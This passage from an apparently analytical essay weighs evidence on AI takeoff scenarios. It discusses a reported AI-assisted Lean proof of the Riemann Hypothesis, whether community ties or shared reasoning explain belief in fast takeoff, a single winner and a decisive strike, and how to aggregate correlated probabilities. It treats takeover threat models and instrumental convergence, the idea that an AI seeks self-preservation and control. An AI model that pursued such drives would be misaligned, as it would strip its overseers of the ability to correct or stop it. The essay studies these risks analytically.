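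A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis now exists, and it is hard to say whether it is elegant. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a day later that it was correct. Volunteers then tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) reports that this removed only about 8% and that their version never compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, rewrote the proof instead. Five days after the release, it was down to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original.

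Most of the original length had little to do with the idea behind the proof. The final argument took up 6.6% of it, and the rest built tools, many of them from established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Anthropic needed 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, which has had a human proof since 1995. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said he bet most of his version was unnecessary.

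The proof has a short outline, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes as one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of that estimate. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Two weeks after the release, the evidence leans toward an intricate proof, but that could change quickly.

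Byrnes's argument still holds because it required only that a simple solution be possible. The events around the proof matter more to his position than the proof's length does, and some of them support it while others count against it.

They support his point about suddenness. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that did not work, with 60 copies of itself checking them. It produced a smaller result about the hypothesis, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for approaches like these to lead to a proof. Zador recounts that in October the mathematician Terence Tao said the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. A solution can evidently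 be close even when leading experts see no route to it, and the same could be true of a better learning method.

But a language model made the discovery, working with an expert at a large company. Alpöge says he had prepared for the problem since he was a student, and that he steered the work toward a promising analogy before Claude outpaced him. It is now harder to believe, as Byrnes does, that language models will be ordinary research tools in the search for the missing core, much like a search engine. These models do well on problems where answers can be tested, and researchers can test a new learning method by running it. If a model finds the core, it is more likely to do so inside a company with millions of artificial researchers than in the small, unknown group Byrnes has in mind. His doubt that language models will become superintelligent also looks weaker, although proving a theorem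 falls far short of his own test of founding a billion-dollar company.

The proof also fits Hanson's picture of how innovation works. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Claude and Alpöge combined a very large number of existing results that other people had produced over more than a century.

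### What the gains cost

The brain is the best evidence that a powerful mind needs little computing power. By one rough estimate, a human lifetime of brain activity takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the operations would cost only $20 million. But this is the price of running a method that evolution had already found, and we don't know how much people would have to spend to find it.

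Progress with today's methods has taken a lot of computing and money. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, equal to about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune, though much of that is for serving customers rather than research. Once the models existed, some results took far less. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them.

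The first version of the Riemann proof was about 230 times longer than it had to be, whereas Byrnes expects the first version of a brain-like method to be nearly efficient. But removing the excess after the main discovery took less than a week. Proof length is a poor stand-in for the efficiency of a learning method, but this case shows that a long list of remaining improvements need not mean a long wait if AI can make them.

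That is better evidence for fast progress than for the claim that gains take little work, because the work still had to be done and AI did it quickly. Whether such gains continue depends on the returns to research effort, and estimates of those returns are too uncertain to settle the question.

### A result that would separate the two views

After AlphaGo Zero, a reader told Hanson that he would change his mind in Yudkowsky's favor if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform after all, or if long-run data showed that AI systems gain ability without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

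Neuroscientists are nowhere near such a consensus. They have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. AI systems are hard to judge because it isn't obvious what to count. The basic design of a transformer has stayed short, while the work of choosing data, building exercises and running the computers has grown. According to the scoring of the 2008 debate, the paper on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with work on the architecture.

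A more direct test would leave one field out of the training. Suppose a new learning method raises a model's scores by 20 points in each of ten fields, including law. The developer then retrains the model with the same computing power but without the new legal texts and exercises. If the law score still rises by nearly 20 points, the improvement came from something the fields share, as the compact view predicts. If it hardly rises, the gains came from separate training in each field, as Hanson would expect. A gain of 8 points would suggest that about two-fifths of the improvement was general.

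One such result could be a quirk of law, so the developer would have to repeat the test with other fields, including some that use images or have no answers a computer can check. The two views differ most about fields of those two kinds. AI companies have a commercial reason to run smaller versions of this experiment, since they need to know which training data is worth paying for, and some may already have a good idea of the answer.

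## Whether shared reasoning or shared company explains the agreement

Two people who both expect a fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike may have separately accepted a premise, such as the compact view, and inferred the rest. Or they may have taken all three beliefs at once from the writers they read, the organization that employs them or the people they live with. People who already agree may also seek one another out, in which case their shared community did not cause the agreement.

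The two explanations' predictions differ most when an argument fails. Someone who inferred from the compact view that a decisive strike would happen should become less sure of the strike if that view turns out to be wrong, whereas someone who got both beliefs from friends will probably keep believing in the strike until the friends stop.

### From Good to the AI companies

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

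Yudkowsky founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say that his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring them into the field. He and Hanson argued about foom on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers still meet, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. Bostrom wrote a paper on AI ethics with Yudkowsky and reached a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic.

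So most people who have argued for the three beliefs know one another or are connected through a few acquaintances. But their best-known opponents belong to the same circle. Hanson shared the blog, Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Christiano has debated Yudkowsky for years. Knowing one another seems to have affected what these people argued about much more than what they concluded.

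### What studies of the community can show

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as one "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then notices that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

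Money and friendship strengthen these connections. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings, and some live with and date only people from the same circles. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

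*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as a warning of monoculture, because the community's members rely so heavily on trust and reputation. That worry is reasonable, but how a community recruits and funds people doesn't show how many of them would have believed the same things anyway. Physicists also learn from a few textbooks and hire one another's students, yet they agree about thermodynamics because the evidence for it is good.

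*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a stronger claim by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have common roots in twentieth-century eugenics, overlapping members and the same wealthy supporters, and that together they drive the race to build general AI.

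In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that this mistakes the shared premises of a debate for a creed. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. Both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan adds that people often accept some of the seven sets of ideas and reject others.

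Disagreement over the three beliefs supports Brennan. Jaiswal's list of the bundle's wealthy supporters includes Vitalik Buterin, who rejects the idea of a single winner and doubts that a decisive strike would work. A shared ideology may explain why all these people take advanced AI seriously, but it is a poor explanation of beliefs they disagree about.

### Skeptics have company too

People on each side give social explanations for the other side's views. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that to overcome skepticism about AI risk, it is important to understand its causes and the culture that supports it. He thinks many skeptics do not know the literature, and that skill at building AI is not the same as expertise in its safety. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers say complacency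 and denial are delaying safety work. On the other side, two attribute the public's fear of AI to fiction and culture, one blames male status anxiety, and one compares talk of doom to religion.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields. AI ethics is the study of harms such as discrimination, and its researchers often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Across 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025, 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety specialist. For ethics researchers, 68.2% were with another ethics specialist.

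These figures probably overstate the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together, so some of the similarity between them is automatic. People can also work with others who study the same subject without deferring to them.

Pressure to conform could also come from employers and funders. The studies by Ahmed and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same issue of the journal *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the editors as arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If shared company were enough to discredit belief in a fast takeover, it would discredit disbelief too. It is more useful to ask whether the members of any group would have noticed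 if they were wrong.

### When another believer adds evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a newcomer who cannot judge a technical dispute and is tempted to count the experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right as often as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four only passed it on.

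Goldman shows that the value of a second believer depends on a ratio:

chance that the second person agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second person agrees if the claim is false

Both chances assume that the first person already believes the claim. If the chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the second person's belief adds no evidence about the claim.

Suppose a newcomer starts with even odds that takeoff will be fast. One expert believes it will be, and is four times as likely to believe this if it is true as if it is false, so the newcomer moves to 80%. A second expert also believes it, but would agree with the first 90% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, so the newcomer should stay at 80%. If the second expert would agree 90% of the time when the first was right but only 45% of the time when the first was wrong, their agreement would be twice as likely if takeoff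 will be fast, and the newcomer should move to 89%.

According to Goldman, a second believer can add evidence for a belief in two ways. They can reach it independently, such as through a new experiment, or they can test the first believer's reasons against objections that person never considered and still agree. Agreement can therefore count as evidence even when it has a common source. A thousand readers of *Superintelligence* can strengthen Bostrom's case if they would have rejected a bad argument.

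Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that opinions can still count when they are not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, answers a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey. If a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam, but only after checking that the classmate is good at logic, the copied answer seems to add some support. Barnett replies that the support comes from the check, and would be just as strong if the student then fell ill and missed the exam.

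Barnett's rule is that agreement adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty. If two people are each right five times out of six and one always copies the other, their agreement leaves us 83% confident. If they work independently, both are right 25 times in 36 and both are wrong once in 36, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is 25/26, or about 96%.

People can be predictable without copying anyone. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. If none of them can misapply the method, their opinions count as a single opinion, even if they have never met.

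If a hundred researchers infer a decisive strike from the compact view of intelligence by the same steps, their agreement about the strike is only slightly stronger evidence than one researcher's opinion. Their number adds evidence only on questions where they might have disagreed, such as whether the compact view is true or whether one of the steps is sound.

Selection can also make agreement uninformative. Suppose 1,000 students read an argument for a fast takeover, and everyone it persuades joins a forum. A good argument would persuade 300 of them and a bad one 200. In either case, a visitor to the forum would find that everyone agreed. To learn anything about the argument, the visitor would have to know how many readers had not joined.

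Agreement between habitual opponents can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent strangers, because opponents rarely make the same mistake. Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fast progress will be, but he agrees that a sudden enough jump would give one project a decisive lead. His agreement probably supports the inference from fast progress to a single winner more than the agreement of another hundred enthusiastic readers of Bostrom would.

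Goldman's hardest case is a bias that affects a whole field, because consulting more of its members doesn't help. He cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Safety groups depend on donors who fear advanced AI, and AI companies depend on investors who expect great things from it. Both have a financial reason to emphasize how powerful AI will become, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks.

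### A correlation that fits both explanations

Field's survey of AI experts asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", which means that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain control, because both would help it reach the goal. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. With 111 respondents, the true value could plausibly be from −0.05 to −0.40.

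People may agree because they learned the same argument and it worried them, or because they joined a group and picked up its vocabulary and worries together. Some may have been worried already and gone looking for the literature. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the correlation between knowing the research and being worried cannot show which came first.

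The survey's seven or so safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. Their average rating for "overstated" was about 1.7 points, or 1.4 standard deviations, below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other 104 respondents. Most of the seven would have learned the argument and joined the social circle at the same time, in the fellowship program they shared.

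In the same survey, 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least 14% therefore accepted roughly this conclusion without knowing much about the term. They may have worked it out themselves or seen it in films.

The other result concerns "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people who knew the term agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest, even though the term has no direct connection with off switches. The difference seems to reflect time spent with the safety literature more than the effect of a particular argument. People who know one of the two terms usually know the other. The evidence is weak, though, because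 only about 25 people knew the term, and about four of them agreed.

### What happened when the small project lost support

The rise of large language models was a natural test of the two explanations. Many safety researchers once pictured a small group finding the core of intelligence and racing ahead. Byrnes still expects something like this, but most researchers who take explosive progress seriously now expect it to come from current methods.

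Suppose a researcher gave small-project foom a 50% chance, and thought a decisive strike was 70% likely if it happened and 10% likely if it didn't. That makes a strike 40% likely overall. If the researcher then lowered the chance of small-project foom to 10% because of language models, the chance of a strike should fall to 16%. A researcher who still said 40% would have to believe that a strike was about 37% likely without small-project foom, and should be able to say what raised that figure from 10%.

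Nobody measured these beliefs in the same people before and after, so the evidence again comes from published arguments, where the three beliefs no longer always appear together. *AI 2027* has a fast takeoff and a strike but no single winner. Supporters of the dominance doctrine still expect a single winner, but for a different reason. If people had adopted the three beliefs as a package, we would expect them to have kept or dropped all three together. The split therefore favors shared reasoning, at least among people who publish detailed arguments.

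Christiano and Kokotajlo made their arguments about gradual takeoffs in 2019, before GPT-3, the 2020 model that convinced many researchers to take large language models seriously. They were therefore not defending an idea that language models had already undermined, which is some evidence against a skeptic's possible objection that believers first decided to keep their conclusion and then found new arguments for it.

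Kokotajlo's case is mixed evidence. He publicly withdrew his main argument, which someone repeating a group's creed would have little reason to do, but he kept the conclusion. He may have had other good reasons for it, or something other than reasoning may have kept him believing it.

### People who arrived by other routes

If the premises lead to the three beliefs, people who encounter those premises outside the community should reach the same conclusions. Thirty-five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, Good reasoned that machines that design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, they were bringing the catastrophe of their own dominance nearer (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). So at least two of the ideas are older than the community.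 But Good wrote mainly about speed and Wiener about control, and neither is known for the full combination of a fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike.

Good and Wiener are also a biased sample, because people who worry about AI still quote them for their conclusions, while hardly anyone quotes the many other scientists who thought about intelligent machines and saw no danger. Good was not an isolated thinker either. He had worked during the Second World War with Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

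A more recent comparison involves Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had known one another for decades when they shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Field notes that Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while LeCun has put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%. On Barnett's account, Hinton's and Bengio's agreement with the safety community counts for much more than a new LessWrong member's, because few people would have predicted it in 2015. LeCun had much the same training and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion, which is hard to explain by company alone. However, the three disagree about whether AI is dangerous in general, and someone can fear AI as much as Hinton does without expecting a single winner.

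### Changing one belief and watching the others

Field also tested the effect of arguments by having respondents read one of four short texts: an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little to rule out chance. Skeptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project hardly changed their views in eight weeks either.

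We would expect such stubbornness if people share their friends' beliefs. We would also expect it from people who had already heard the arguments and made up their minds, or who don't trust a text they can read in five minutes. Only 87 of Field's respondents reached that stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also compared different kinds of warning, and did not try to change anyone's view of intelligence.

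A better experiment would give people evidence about how compact intelligence is, without mentioning takeovers, and test whether their other beliefs changed too. People who had picked up those beliefs from friends might change their minds about intelligence but keep their other beliefs.

Interviewers could also try to measure deference directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own understanding of the world and to avoid deferring to others. A survey could collect two answers for each probability, one on that basis and one that takes other people's opinions into account. If deference makes the three beliefs correlate, the correlation should be stronger in the second set of answers. The method would miss people who absorbed a view from friends years ago and now regard it as their own.

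Training programs offer a way to separate selection from influence. One such program, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Researchers could survey applicants before the program chooses among them and compare them with similar students who never applied. Any difference in views at that stage would come from selection. A year later, they could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, and attribute any gap that had opened between the two groups to the program.

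The program supplies arguments and company together, so a gap would still not show which of them had changed people's minds. Because the mentors disagree with one another, the program could help separate the two by assigning mentors at random among those who suited each participant's research and giving everyone the same readings on both sides of the debate. If participants then tended to share their own mentor's view on whether there will be a single winner or many rivals, the readings could not explain the difference. To check whether the mentors' arguments had persuaded them, researchers could give each group the written arguments of the other group's mentors and see whether anyone changed sides.

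## How linked beliefs change the probability of the whole scenario

Suppose a panel estimates the probability of a fast takeover scenario that requires a fast takeoff, a single winner and a decisive strike. Half the panelists, the believers, give each of these a probability of 0.9, and the other half, the doubters, give each 0.1. Every panelist treats the three as independent, so learning that one was true would not change their estimates of the others.

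The chair could average the panel's answers on each belief, which gives 0.5 every time, and multiply the averages:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Or the chair could start from each panelist's own probability for the whole scenario. That is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a believer and 0.1³ = 0.001 for a doubter, and the average is

(0.729 + 0.001) ÷ 2 = 36.5%

Some forecasters would combine those two numbers using the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The believers' odds are therefore 0.729 ÷ 0.271 = 2.69, and the doubters' are about 0.001. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of 0.052, or a probability of about 4.9%.

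Believers and doubters all put the chance of a mixed outcome, in which only one or two of the three beliefs turn out true, at 27%. Averaging the panelists' own results keeps that figure. Multiplying the panel's average probabilities, which gives the 12.5% figure, treats the beliefs as independent claims that are each 50% likely. That implies a 75% chance of a mixed outcome, which every panelist rejects.

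### Where the difference comes from

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two beliefs, such as a fast takeoff and a single winner. A believer gives both together a probability of 0.81 and a doubter gives them 0.01, so the average is 0.41. Multiplying the average probability of each belief gives only 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance, which measures how far people who give one belief an above-average probability also do so for the other.

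To calculate it, take how far each person's answer on the first question is from the panel's average, multiply by the same distance on the second, and average the results. Believers are 0.4 above average on both questions, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Doubters are 0.4 below on both, and −0.4 × −0.4 is also 0.16. For any panel and any two beliefs that each member treats as independent,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

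0.41 = 0.25 + 0.16

With all three beliefs, the gap grows to 0.24. Each of the three pairs contributes its covariance of 0.16 multiplied by the remaining belief's average of 0.5. (A panel with lopsided opinions would need one more term.)

The gap depends on both how much and how consistently people disagree. If believers gave each belief 0.6 and doubters gave each 0.4, their answers would still be perfectly correlated, but the average for the whole scenario would be 14%, close to the 12.5% from multiplying the average answers. The covariance can also be negative. If half the panel gave a fast takeoff 0.9 and a single winner 0.1, and the other half did the reverse, the average for both together would be 0.09, well below the 0.25 from multiplying the averages. People who accept some of the beliefs and doubt others therefore make the gap smaller.

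Longer arguments make the problem worse. With six beliefs instead of three, the original panel's averages multiply to 1.6%, while its members' own results average 27%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* argues in six steps that AI could cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. In 2023, a group of superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment estimated the probabilities of the steps at 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. The group's combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. We would expect such a gap if the same people gave high answers at several steps, but the company's method of summarizing the answers could also produce one.

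Some critics see a "multiple-stage fallacy" in arguments like Carlsmith's, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a cautious probability and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and has restated his argument with fewer steps. He also replies that people who never split a claim up can overlook how many things have to be true at once. Both points are right, and splitting the claim does no harm if each person multiplies their own numbers before anyone averages the results.

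It isn't enough to ask about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Believers on the panel think a single winner is 90% likely if takeoff is fast, doubters think it is 10% likely, and the plain average is still 50%. The believers' answer should count nine times as much here, because they consider a fast takeoff nine times as likely:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

Multiplying this by the 0.5 for a fast takeoff gives the correct average of 0.41.

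### One person who cannot decide

The same numbers can describe a single researcher who gives the compact view of intelligence even odds. If the view is true, she thinks each of the three beliefs is 90% likely, and if it is false, 10%. Asked about them one at a time, she says 50% to each. But the chance that all three are true is

0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 36.5%

If the researcher multiplies her three separate answers, she gets 12.5%. This is a mistake because it treats the compact view as if it could be true when she thinks about takeoff and false when she thinks about a strike. Given her other numbers, the rules of probability require her to give the whole scenario a probability of 36.5%, whereas a panel's chair can debate how to combine different people's opinions.

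She can reach the same figure step by step. She starts with a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. News of one would raise her confidence in the compact view from 50% to 90%, and her probability of a single winner from 50% to 82%. If a single winner then emerged, she would put the chance of a decisive strike at 89%. Multiplying the probabilities of the three events gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%.

The link also raises the probability that all three beliefs are false, from 12.5% to 36.5%, so the probability that at least one is true falls from 87.5% to 63.5%. Noticing the link should make a government more concerned if it worried only about the full scenario, and less concerned if it worried about any one of the three beliefs being true.

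For the belief in a single winner, 90% is a high estimate, because a simple method is also easy to copy. Suppose the researcher thinks a single winner is only 60% likely if the compact view is true, and leaves her other numbers unchanged. The whole scenario then has a probability of 24%, compared with 9% if she multiplies her separate answers. So the gap is still large even when the compact view is only fairly weakly connected to one of the beliefs.

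Links can also arise because events affect one another. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive advanced AI: technical barriers stop its progress, people ban the research, the AI's goals are harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

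Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people might need trustworthy AI for detection. If half the possible methods of detection need it, those methods will fail whenever the attempt to give AI harmless goals fails. Detection then has only a 25% chance of success, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% by adding methods that depend on a successful ban. Both increases assume that the different kinds of detection are equally likely, a principle Grossi admits is controversial, so the direction of the change is more convincing than its size.

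### A link that no panelist believes in

No one on the panel thinks a fast takeoff would make a single winner more likely. Yet when the chair averages their probabilities for every combination of outcomes, a fast takeoff raises the chance of a single winner from 50% to 82%. The philosopher Robert Laddaga raised this problem in 1977 as an objection to Keith Lehrer's proposal for how experts could reach a consensus. Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) states the underlying mathematical point that two events every expert considers independent will usually not be independent in the averaged probabilities.

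Switching to another method does not solve the problem in general. According to *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), Christian Genest and Carl Wagner showed in 1987 that the problem affects a much wider class of methods, including every geometric average that doesn't simply adopt one person's opinion. Their result requires at least five possible outcomes, so it applies to three yes-or-no beliefs, which have eight combinations.

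This isn't a serious defect, because a group doesn't always have to keep the independence its members agree on. Suppose half of a group is sure that two dice are fair, and the other half is sure that both are loaded, so that each lands on six half the time. They all agree that one roll has no effect on the other. But for someone who doesn't know which half is right, a six on the first die is evidence that both are loaded, and raises the chance of a six on the second from 33% to 42%. The average includes this uncertainty about who is right, which no member of the group has.

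Dietrich and List also doubt that groups should preserve independence that is merely accidental, but they would preserve it when it reflects how events cause one another. Even this kind of independence calls for care, because although the dice don't affect each other, it would still be a mistake to ignore the first roll.

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) considers the weaker requirement of preserving independence only between basic events. It would then matter whether a fast takeoff is independent of a single winner, but not whether some complicated combination of the two is independent of a third event.

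### Votes on the premises and votes on the conclusion

Yes-or-no votes can produce a sharper conflict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both premises, another only the contract, and the third only the breach. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. The verdict depends on whether the court votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

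Another of their examples has three premises, and its pattern of votes could arise with the three beliefs about AI:

| Panelist | Fast takeoff | Single winner | Decisive strike | Whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of this panel accepts each belief, but nobody accepts the whole scenario. Multiplying the shares would give 30%, which is too high because panelists who accept one belief are less likely to accept another.

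List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every possible set of rational opinions, treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give complete and logically consistent answers. To remove the conflict, a group has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could, for example, vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox also disappears when voters can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so its answers are as consistent as that person's.

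A panel of believers and doubters meets this condition. If most of the panel are believers, it accepts all three beliefs and the whole scenario. The same clustering that prevents a contradiction between votes makes the product of the averages wrong. Majority voting avoids this error because it ignores the minority, whereas an average includes both groups.

Combining probabilities allows more compromise than combining yes-or-no judgments. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of conditions lead to averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments, meaning that one person's opinions determine the group's.

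In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) apply to probabilities the idea of deciding premises first. They think it is natural for a group to settle the probabilities of basic events, such as rain and heat, before those of combinations, such as "rain and heat". They do not recommend simply multiplying the basic probabilities, because the group also needs an estimate of how strongly the events go together, which it might take from its members' own probabilities.

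This last suggestion would fail on the panel of believers and doubters. Each member treats the beliefs as independent, so the estimated correlation would be zero, and the chair would again get a probability of 0.25 for a fast takeoff and a single winner. A probability of 0.41 requires a correlation of 0.64, which comes entirely from the disagreement between members.

The result also depends on which premises the chair considers basic. Suppose believers are certain of the compact view, doubters are certain it is false, and everyone agrees about what would follow in each case. If the chair first averages their opinions on the compact view, that view gets a probability of 50% and the whole scenario gets 36.5%. If the chair instead averages their opinions on each of the three beliefs and multiplies the results, the scenario gets 12.5%. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test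 identifies the basic premises. Here, the choice depends on whether a single view of intelligence lies behind the three beliefs.

### When each answer makes sense

The 36.5% average is the best answer if either the believers or the doubters are roughly right and the chair has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues on the same grounds that we should average the results of all the models if one gives good probabilities, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which one is good.

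Averaging also makes sense when people learned their probabilities from different sets of data, as *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) argues. For example, two schools have 100 students each. At one, 90% study French and 90% play an instrument, and at the other, 10% do each. Within each school, the two activities are unrelated, so 81 students do both at the first and one does at the second. In the merged records, 82 of 200 students do both, or 41%, which is the average of the two schools' rates. Multiplying the overall shares, which are 50% for each activity, would wrongly give 25%.

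The 12.5% makes sense if believers differ from doubters only in giving higher probabilities on almost any question, and the evidence supports a probability of about 50% for each belief. The covariance then reflects people's habits, and the chair should ignore it. The 12.5% would also make sense if the evidence supported a middle position on intelligence, under which each belief had an independent 50% chance. The chair then has to reject both groups' numbers, including the 27% that both give to a mixed outcome.

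The case for the 4.9% is that the doubters' near-certainty might contain information, which has little effect on an average. If doubters lowered their probability for each belief from 0.1 to 0.05, the average for the whole scenario would stay at about 36.5%, while the geometric figure would fall from 4.9% to 1.8%. This sensitivity is useful when people have good reasons for extreme numbers. Here, however, the doubters' 0.1% comes from multiplying three moderate guesses. If they had allowed for some connection between the beliefs and said 1%, the geometric figure would have been 14%.

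Dietrich and List give a more theoretical argument for geometric averaging when everyone has the same information, as they might after a long discussion. This method gives the same result whether the panelists update on new evidence before or after the chair combines their opinions. Suppose the panel learns something that is four times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. The geometric average rises from 4.9% to 17% in either order. With ordinary averaging, the result is 46% if the panelists update first and 70% if the chair averages first.

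That objection to averaging depends on believers and doubters keeping equal weight. The new evidence also favors the believers, who had expected something like it. If the chair therefore raises their weight from 50% to 76%, averaging gives 70% in either order. The conflict then disappears for a chair who thinks one group is right.

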